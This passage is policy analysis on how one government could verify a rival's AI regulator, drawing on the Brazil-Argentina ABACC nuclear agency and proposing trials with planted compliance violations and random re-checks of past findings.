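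Much of the disagreement over certifying states depends on what B suspects. If B thinks A's regulator is honest but overworked, certifying A is a sensible way to find out, and publishing the weaknesses may help fix them. Certification is little use if B thinks A told D to cheat. Supporters of certifying states usually have overworked regulators in mind, while critics are usually thinking of governments that cheat deliberately.

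Brazil and Argentina, which had both run secretive nuclear programmes, found an arrangement between the two positions. In 1991 they created a joint agency, ABACC, whose Brazilian inspectors check Argentine sites and whose Argentine inspectors check Brazilian ones. Neither country has to trust the other's regulator or admit inspectors from a power it regards as hostile. But the two countries had already begun to reconcile before they created the agency, which Washington and Beijing have not done.

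A trial could settle part of the question. A and B could each hide 20 violations, such as a missing test log or 200 undeclared chips, in the records of an old model and a small data centre. A's regulator and a visiting team would then search the same records separately. If the regulator found 17 and the visitors found nine, foreign inspection would add little to the domestic one. If the regulator found only five, B would know that it could put very little trust in a certificate based on the regulator's work.

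A trial like this measures competence, since A would take care to behave well during it. Honesty would take longer to test. B could pick 20 of the regulator's past findings at random and have them re-checked. If the regulator had falsified one in ten, B would have an 88 per cent chance of catching at least one. But B would probably miss a single lie about a secret model that mattered. B would still depend on chip counts, whistleblowers and its own intelligence to catch that, however good A's record was.

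The talks between Washington and Beijing could produce some early evidence. Once the two governments agree on how to test models, either could show the other its results for a retired model and let the other repeat the tests. Refusing even that would support the critics, because a retired model holds few secrets.
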